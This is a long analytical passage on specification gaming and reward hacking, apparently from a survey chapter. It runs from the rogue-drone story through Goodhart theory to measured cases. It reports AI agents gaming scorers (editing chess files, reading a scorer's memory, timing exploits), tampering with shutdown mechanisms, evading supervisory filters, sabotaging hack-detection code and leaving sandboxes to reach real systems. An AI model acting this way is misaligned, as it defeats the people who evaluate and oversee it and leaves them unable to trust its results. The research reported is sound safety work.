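*Enter the Matrix* proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulated world where it seems to keep earning reward. In the example, the drone would collect the 40 missing points there, so the veto would not reduce its total reward.

No solution that relies on the reward alone appears able to work in every environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers five criteria for corrigible agents (roughly, those that let people correct them or shut them down). It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five in every environment of a class where the agent has an off switch and can rewire its own reward. The result does not imply that any particular drone would resist its operator, and it does not cover simulators in which the agent cannot rewire its reward.

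Researchers also disagree about whether complete indifference is desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps the requirement that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, at least in specified circumstances, but drops the requirement that they not cause such requests. On this view, a drone that detected patients in the building it was about to bomb should be free to prompt its operator to call off the strike.

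### Contrived or plausible?

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. He told DefenseScoop (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...*, 2023) that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". He may be right, but the review determines whether a drone reaches the battlefield, and Hamilton's story was about training. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, agrees that such a drone would fail the review and argues that testing is meant to find such behaviour. Wood worries that public alarm over failures in testing would encourage developers to hide them.

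The War Zone raised a more technical objection, asking why the drone lost points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have made such attacks impossible. This is a fair criticism of the first half of the story, because a ban on firing at the operator's base works regardless of how many points are at stake. But a list of forbidden targets can be as incomplete as a list of penalties, and a ban on firing wouldn't stop the drone from flying behind a hill. Calling the reward a basic design error neither supports nor undermines the scenario's realism, because the boat race and the flipped brick also began with basic errors.

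*The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, published in the journalist's newsletter Forever Wars, takes Hamilton's side. It argues that the denial misses the point, because human approval of each strike is only "window dressing" when a drone can get rid of the person who gives it. This is true of a drone that treats silence as permission, but not of one that needs an explicit yes to fire, since getting rid of the operator would disarm it.

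Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written several books on military AI, was sceptical of the story when he heard it but called it a good thought experiment. He told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in reinforcement learning rarely comes from an agent understanding its situation and turning on its controller. More often, the agent follows its instructions literally or exploits a flaw in its reward. This distinction makes the story much less frightening but no less plausible, because attacking the operator can increase the agent's reward even if the agent has no concept of an operator.

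Some experiments suggest that agents can learn to get around supervision. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter trained to block its actions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which some recent models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Neither case involved an attack on a person, and no agent in the documented combat cases acted against its supervisor.

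Hamilton's story illustrates how a reward for destroying targets can make a veto an obstacle. It cannot show how often training would lead a drone to evade the veto, because whoever invented the story also chose the premises. Researchers could begin to measure this by training the same drone in two simulators, one in which the vetoes stop when the operator dies and one in which they continue. Accidental attacks on the operator should be about equally common in both, so a higher rate of attacks in the first would mean that the drone had learned to attack the operator to stop the vetoes.

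## Why gaming is expected to grow with capability

A drone that never hits its operator's station during training cannot learn that doing so pays. A drone that practises for longer, or has more weapons to try, is more likely to stumble on the discovery. Many researchers therefore expect specification gaming to get worse as agents improve. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rewards for complex tasks leave out part of the goal.
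2. More capable agents find more of the behaviours that score highly.
3. Beyond some point, the highest-scoring behaviours sacrifice what the reward left out.
4. Designers do not close the gaps as fast as agents find them.

The argument needs the premise about designers because they could otherwise improve the reward whenever they improved the agent.

An agent can become more capable in several ways. Longer training gives the search more attempts. A larger network can represent more complicated policies. More actions give an agent more ways to earn reward, including bad ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer. An agent without the tool could not do this. Finally, an agent may have a better model of its situation. More training makes a dogfighting network fly better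 but teaches it nothing about its designers, whereas a language model may have learned both what its designers want and how they will check.

### What rewards leave out

Designers tend to reward what they can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simpler example of a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

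*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) takes as an axiom that an evaluation covers only K of the N dimensions of quality in an agent's work, with K smaller than N. Wang and Huang argue that using one overall score does not avoid this limit, because a single number gives feedback on only one dimension, however complicated the system that produces it.

That answer is unconvincing because their own model adds all the qualities into one number, and an agent rewarded with that number would have nothing to game. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single score can rank every outcome correctly. A convoy's arrival is close to such a score because it depends on navigation, gunnery and timing together, but it happens too rarely to train on alone. The premise is therefore strong for missions whose goal is hard to measure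 or rarely achieved, but it fails for Go, where the winner is known after every game.

### Finding more of what scores

If an agent can represent new policies as well as its old ones, its best available score can only stay the same or rise, although training may not find the policy that achieves it. More attempts make finding it more likely. Suppose an exploit turns up by chance in one attempt out of 1,000 and scores higher than anything else. A designer who keeps the best of ten attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of selecting the exploit. The chance rises to about 10 per cent with 100 attempts and 63 per cent with 1,000.

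A wider search is also more likely to find good tactics, so it need not lead to worse gaming. Wahi argues that the outcome depends on where the score's errors lie. The score may still be accurate far from ordinary behaviour, and a small change may be enough to reach an exploit. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt, without extra training or a larger model, raised the share of a language model's explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

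Better understanding might reduce gaming, because a capable agent can work out what its designers meant. In *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, stronger models gamed less, which the paper attributes partly to their grasp of the intentions behind the tests. But an agent can understand a goal without having been trained to pursue it. The models METR tested could state what users wanted and still exploited the scoring code.

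An agent that understands its situation also understands its evaluator, and it can use that understanding to do the task or to fool the evaluator. Training influences which it does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates a model's reasoning about whether a solution does the task from its reasoning about whether the evaluator will accept it. In its experiments, visible gaming appeared only in models that also showed a measurable tendency to reason about the evaluator and its weaknesses. Three families of models scored higher on a probe for this tendency after training to follow instructions (Llama 3, for example, went from 0.65 to 0.82), though safety training partly kept them from acting on it.

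### When features compete

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a reward reduces the features it omits when they depend on the same resources as the rewarded ones. In their model, a state of the world has L features, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are used up, increasing one feature means decreasing another. Each feature has a minimum value. The reward depends on only J of the features, where J < L, and the agent increases its reward until it reaches or approaches the maximum.

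Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded feature, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the textbook's drone has 100 units of battery energy, spending x on coverage and keeping y for the flight home. Coverage is worth √x and the reserve is worth √y, so both have diminishing returns, and the true value is their sum. The reward is based only on coverage.

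| Energy for coverage | Energy in reserve | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the top row, moving one unit from the reserve to coverage gains about 0.11 and loses about 0.06. When 80 units already go to coverage, the same move gains 0.06 and loses 0.11, but the reward still includes only the gain. The drone would be at its best if training stopped at 50 units. A more capable agent that reached 100 would score higher but be less useful than the drone in the top row.

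The loss is limited here because a battery's charge cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss has no such limit. The condition is that, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is closed and bounded when the features' minimum values are ignored. Optimising any fixed, incomplete reward then eventually pushes the true value down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete reward for which this is not guaranteed. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad.

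### Proxies that hold up

The drone example depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were x + y, every row of the table would be worth 100 and leaving out the reserve would do no harm. If a unit of coverage were always worth more than a unit of reserve, training on coverage alone would keep improving the drone. Features may also improve together, as when smoother flying both steadies a drone's camera and saves its battery. Some proxies therefore stay good when optimized hard, as in the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

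An agent may also pursue the omitted feature to some extent. Wang and Huang model this with a number λ between 0 and 1, the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the reward rather than the true goal. With λ at one half, the drone maximises √x + ½√y, so it spends 80 of its 100 units on coverage and keeps 20. With a 400-unit battery, it spends 320 and keeps 80. It still keeps too little, since an even split would be best, but its reserve quadruples and its true value doubles from 13.4 to 26.8.

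More capability, in the sense of more resources, has improved this drone even though it neglects the reserve. This is compatible with Wang and Huang's main theorem, which states that evaluated agents put less effort into unevaluated qualities than would be ideal. The claim that more capable agents do more harm is much stronger, and Wang and Huang offer it only as a conjecture, in which an agent above some threshold of capability starts spending resources on making its work harder to evaluate.

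### Why the true reward turns down

In the drone's table, the true value rises before it falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They use the same picture as Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it.

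Training roughly follows the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also increases the true reward as long as the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it turns and moves along the face. The new direction still increases the proxy reward but may decrease the true reward.

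The escort drone example illustrates the turn in two dimensions. Suppose the drone's reward is 2 points for shooting down an attacker near the convoy and 1 point for shooting down an aircraft after a long chase. The navy values a kill near the convoy at 2 and a chase at −1, because a chase leaves the ships unprotected. The reward rises most steeply when the drone adds two nearby kills for every chase. Only four attackers come near the convoy, and the drone has time for at most five chases.

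| Stage of training | Nearby kills | Chases | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No more nearby attackers | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| End | 4 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

Training improves the drone until it reaches the limit on nearby kills. After that, it can raise the reward only by adding chases, and the true value falls by half.

The true value falls along the face because the reward's direction is further from the true goal's direction (53 degrees) than from the perpendicular to the face (27 degrees). If chases were useless but harmless, the reward's direction would be only 27 degrees from the true goal's, and the true value would level off instead of falling. A proxy closer in direction to the true goal is therefore safer. Longer training is riskier because the climb hits more faces and each turn takes it further from the proxy's own direction.

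### How often it happened

Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small artificial environments, including grids, random networks of up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then trained policies on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked and then fell.

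That share depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it does not estimate how often a real designer's reward would fail. Designers tend to make mistakes about whatever is hard to measure, rather than at random, so their share could be higher or lower. The experiments do show that the pattern is common even when rewards are not specially constructed to produce it, although no such fall occurred about four times in five.

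Further experiments varied one property at a time. The number of states made no significant difference. Policies that gave more weight to later rewards did slightly worse, with an average fall of about 1 per cent of the full reward range for the most farsighted and 0.3 per cent for the least. The fall was slightly smaller with more actions, at about 0.7 per cent with 16 actions and 0.85 per cent with two. This is some evidence that more actions do not always make gaming worse, although the actions in these environments were arbitrary moves. The experiments did not test the effect of adding a new kind of power, such as giving a drone a missile or a radio jammer.

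### Stopping early

If the true reward peaks during training, designers could stop at the peak, but they cannot see it. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that uses only the proxy and an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × |R|,

where the distance is between the policies' points and |R| is the proxy's gain per unit of distance when nothing blocks the climb. A slow gain means that the climb has turned far from the proxy's direction, so some true reward within the limit could now be falling.

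For the escort drone, |R| is √5, or about 2.24. If the designers know that the angle is at most 53 degrees, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 ≈ 1.79. The climb gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the nearby attackers run out, and then only 1. Training therefore stops at the turn, where the true value is 6. If the designers wrongly believe that the angle is at most 20 degrees, the threshold drops to about 0.77 and training continues to the end, where the true value is only 3.

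Stopping early also loses true reward when the proxy is better than the designers feared. If chases were worth the 1 point that the reward gives them, stopping at the turn would leave the drone with a true value of 10 instead of 13. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The line they fitted to the cases with a fall matches the data only loosely, but it suggests that stopping early neither gained nor lost reward overall when the fall would have been about a fifth of the full reward range.

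The rule suits tasks where a fall would be disastrous and a mediocre agent is acceptable. It is harder to apply to a combat simulator, where designers would have to estimate the visit counts from sample flights and know how wrong their reward could be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements to estimate the angle, but Weiss's point that real combat provides little data applies to the experts too.

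### Can designers keep up?

Designers can also change the reward as they go. In the battery example, they could reward coverage until it used 50 units and then also reward the reserve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that such a method keeps improving the true value under three conditions. The reward must always cover the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, the agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly relative to how often the designers check. Greater capability makes the last condition harder to meet, since a fast agent might go from 50 units to 100 between checks.

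They also considered an agent that keeps every feature omitted from the reward at its current level. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect features they had not thought to list.

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation will fall behind as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check (whether the agent uses it properly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, T tools require

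T + T(T − 1) ÷ 2

checks. Suppose a team can afford three checks per tool. With five tools, it can make all 15 checks. With 20 tools, it can make 60 out of 210, and with 50 tools, 150 out of 1,275. The proof is correct if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. However, it treats each interaction as something that needs its own check. A test of whether the convoy arrives covers many interactions between radar, guns and radio at once, and most of the remaining pairs may hardly matter.

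### What constrained training has achieved

Constraints are another way to limit gaming as agents become more capable. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to clean four dirty cells on a small grid. The reward came from a sensor that could not detect dirt under a rug. A robot trained on this reward alone covered dirt with rugs and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for finishing a run still holding dirt. The robot trained with this penalty covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin, with the same final sensor score as the first robot.

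This result is less impressive than it sounds because Osei already knew both exploits and wrote the penalty to match them. The second robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. In an earlier version, the robot went back towards its old performance after the demonstrations dropped out of its training data. The final robot still ended its run holding a piece of dirt, one of the two things the penalty was supposed to prevent.

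Designers can penalise an agent for departing from familiar behaviour without having a list of exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on several tasks besides traffic, including setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The table shows the true reward, where closer to zero is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Training on the true reward |
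|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy, while the policy trained with the penalty did better than the base policy. In traffic and insulin, the penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns, it achieved only 11 per cent. These results are best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which a real designer could not do.

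Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid that shortcut. They train the agent against the worst true reward that still has a chosen correlation with the proxy under familiar behaviour. Their agents outscored Laidlaw and colleagues' on such worst-case rewards. Designers still have to guess the correlation, and it doesn't cover situations that the base policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the designers know every feature that matters. It did best when that was true and less well when the true reward included a feature they had left out.

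In language models, it is also possible to intervene on the model's internal activity as it works. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, significantly reduced gaming this way without a correspondingly large loss of ability, and adjustments derived from coding tasks also helped in other domains. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models practised on tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of later tests. Neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training to be harmless eliminated this. Because the practice tasks were artificial, the result is better evidence that gaming can persist after attempts to remove it than that it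 usually does.

This work shows that designers can reduce gaming considerably when they know the exploit or have a good base policy. It does not settle whether they can keep doing so as agents improve, because none of these constrained-training experiments tested successively stronger agents against successively better defences. Constraints also shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights, as Laidlaw and colleagues remark.

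### What would refute the argument

| Premise | Theorem or observation? | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards omit part of the goal | Observation | Complex missions whose whole goal designers can score often enough for training |
| Capable agents find more high-scoring behaviours | Theorem about the best policy available, observation about what training finds | Known exploits that stronger agents keep missing |
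| The highest scores sacrifice what was omitted | Theorem under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, observation about which tasks meet them | Omitted features that hold steady or improve as scores rise |
| Designers fall behind | Observation, with a theorem that depends on how Wang and Huang count qualities | Outside testers who find fewer exploits in each new generation of agents, despite equal effort |

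To test directly whether gaming grows with capability, researchers would keep the reward fixed while the agents improved. They would choose the tasks in advance, measure the features the reward omits separately, and change one kind of capability at a time, such as the length of training or the number of actions. If the true reward kept rising with the score even for the strongest agents, the argument would be wrong about those tasks. If gaming declined only when designers also improved the reward, that would show that designers can keep up with the agents, but a fixed reward could still become more dangerous as agents improved.

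## What has been measured as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came close to the test the argument calls for. They kept each reward fixed, made the agents more capable, and measured the true reward separately. Later work on language models tests more capable agents but is less controlled, because companies change the training along with the model.

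### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: driving a few automated cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, where the player scores by destroying enemies. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a deliberate flaw. Some gave part of the goal too little weight. Others used a related quantity, such as speed instead of journey time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

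In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Under five of the nine proxies, agents with larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, and the agents' behaviour changed at the same point. They call these sudden shifts phase transitions.

The clearest case produced the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues' cars learned when trained on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while large networks stopped the merging car on the ramp. Stopping it raises the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 90 km/h. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 100 km/h and the average is about 95. Over 15 kilometres, everyone's journey takes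 10 minutes if the car merges. If it waits an hour before setting off, the average journey takes about 12 minutes, although the other 20 drivers save a minute each.

A designer who had tested only the small networks would have had no reason to expect this. The small networks behaved sensibly, and the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even where hacking occurred.

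The team also varied three other kinds of capability, each in a single task.

| What improved | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of control | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | Pandemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Longer training under this proxy did harm but larger networks did not, so capability should not be treated as a single quantity.

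Four of the nine proxies held up as networks grew. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe for ever.)

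Two of the five failures also depend heavily on what the researchers chose as the true goal. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true goal was a low total cost for a patient with little money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network's treatment. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions before seeing many people fall ill. The traffic cases are stronger evidence, since almost everyone would agree that leaving a car on the ramp is a failure.

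### Proxy scores and gold scores

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is optimized too heavily for this score.

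Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

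They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured the distance d from the original model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

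Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it gives these results:

| Answers compared | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 60,000 gives a slightly worse result than picking it from 100, even though the winner's proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for this best-of-n selection using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

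Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make the score fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped improving the answers.

The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimise substantially faster. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two policy sizes, though they saw a similar pattern with a second, much larger proxy.

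This result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' less directly than it seems to. Their agents learned each task from scratch, so a larger network could represent strategies that a smaller one could not. Gao and colleagues' policies had already learned to write, and the comparison held their distance from the starting point roughly fixed. A larger network does not automatically optimise the proxy further. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the danger came from how far optimisation went and how good the proxy was.

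Better proxies, whether from larger reward models or more labels, led to higher gold scores, so designers can benefit from improving their evaluators along with their agents. Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of splitting training into k equal rounds and fitting a new reward model to fresh labels for each round. If α and β stay the same, this adds βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 10 to 20.

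The experiment has two limits that matter for stronger systems. The gold model only imitates human judgement, so the experiment misses any behaviour that both people and the gold model wrongly rate highly. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### Models that find the scoring code

A language-model agent can run commands and edit files, so it can come across the program that scores it. It may then game a task it was never trained on.

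In February 2025, Palisade Research published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The researchers told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games and won seven that way. One way it cheated was by editing the file that recorded the position to put its own side far ahead. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, also tried to cheat without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

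That contrast suggests reasoning training made models more inclined to look for a way to win outside normal play, but the models also differed in many other ways. They were also told to win, and no rule barred them from touching the files. Few people would accept an edited board as a win at chess, but an agent given an impossible task on a computer it controls might reasonably be unsure what its user wants.

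METR's report of June 2025 used tasks closer to ordinary work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in about 30 per cent of runs. On a broader set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7 per cent. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but its code searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate. Because the same model's rate can vary this much between tasks, a single percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the task.

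In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to hack. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

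The most useful control changed only the training instructions, which described the hacks as acceptable. The model hacked just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Hacking alone was therefore not enough to cause the wider change, which probably depended on the model learning to do something it understood as wrong. The study can't be used to estimate how often hacking arises, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and selected environments where hacking would be rewarded.

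### Successive models on the same test

METR's figures show that rates from different tests cannot be compared. But some 2026 sources give results for several models on the same test, and most show the rate falling.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents complete tasks with tools and how often they exploit the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 82.0 per cent of tasks and exploited the set-up in 0.6 per cent. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2 per cent, and the benchmark found no exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it example answers, had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially on harder versions.

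*Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger drop. In tests where models operated a computer through its graphical interface, with instructions not to hack, Mythos Preview hacked in 3.8 per cent of cases, compared with 31.6 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 20.6 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the original report, calls Mythos Preview the company's most capable model to date and describes a striking leap in its benchmark scores, so the drop in hacking on this test accompanied a large gain in capability.

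Mythos Preview also found exploits that Anthropic had not seen before, and *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of summaries, describes two. When asked to speed up a training program, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a quick lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data. These exploits may be harder to notice than a crude edit to a test file, but a count of attempts would not show that difference.

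Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to develop. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and access to a hidden copy of the answer. Three of the five models found and used the hidden answer in some runs, often after several games played without cheating, while the other two never did. A model that had used the answer once almost always did so again.

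Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of discovering an exploit in each game and, once it does, uses it in every game from then on. Tests of single games would find cheating in 5 per cent of games. In series of ten, the model would cheat in about 24 per cent of all games, and its chance of cheating in the tenth would be about 40 per cent. A series is closer to the situation of a military agent that keeps its memory over a long campaign.

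None of these comparisons isolates capability. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that companies train their leading models with undisclosed methods, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of optimising a reward from everything else. The falling rates are evidence against the idea that stronger models must hack more, but they would also be expected if capability raised the rate and safety training lowered it by more.

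### Leaving the sandbox

Companies often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests of recent models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

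METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. In a test using known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent.

Two weeks later, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave a fuller account in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They describe a test, Siren, that gives agents routine work in a weak sandbox and leaves something helpful outside it. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and over 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the agent to search for something, but they never authorise it to leave the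 sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first, so the agent can do no real damage.

Siren distinguishes between reaching for outside resources, using them, and using them without reasonable authority, and counts only the last as misaligned. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Yet the newest models still reached for outside resources, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, so the problem can look common or rare depending on which measure is quoted. The 39 and 3.1 per cent figures count any use of outside resources, so they should not be compared with the rates of misaligned use.

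Crossing a boundary is also different from gaming a reward. Suppose an agent asked to repair a server finds an administrator's password outside its sandbox and uses it to make the repair. The agent broke a limit on how it could reach the goal, but the server works, as the user wanted. Another agent could stay inside its sandbox and game the task by changing the server's health check so that it always reports success. An agent that left its sandbox to edit its own score would be doing both. Since either can happen without the other, a fall in one does not show that the other has become less common.

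Describing the sandbox and its limits, and telling the agent to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside it by 68 to 96 per cent. Combined with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands, these instructions reduced misaligned use to zero in five models and 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5. Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models did better even without these measures, but training on examples of respecting boundaries may have contributed.

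### Exercises that reached real targets

The closest current parallel to a military exercise going wrong comes from cybersecurity. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player attacks a fictional organisation's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

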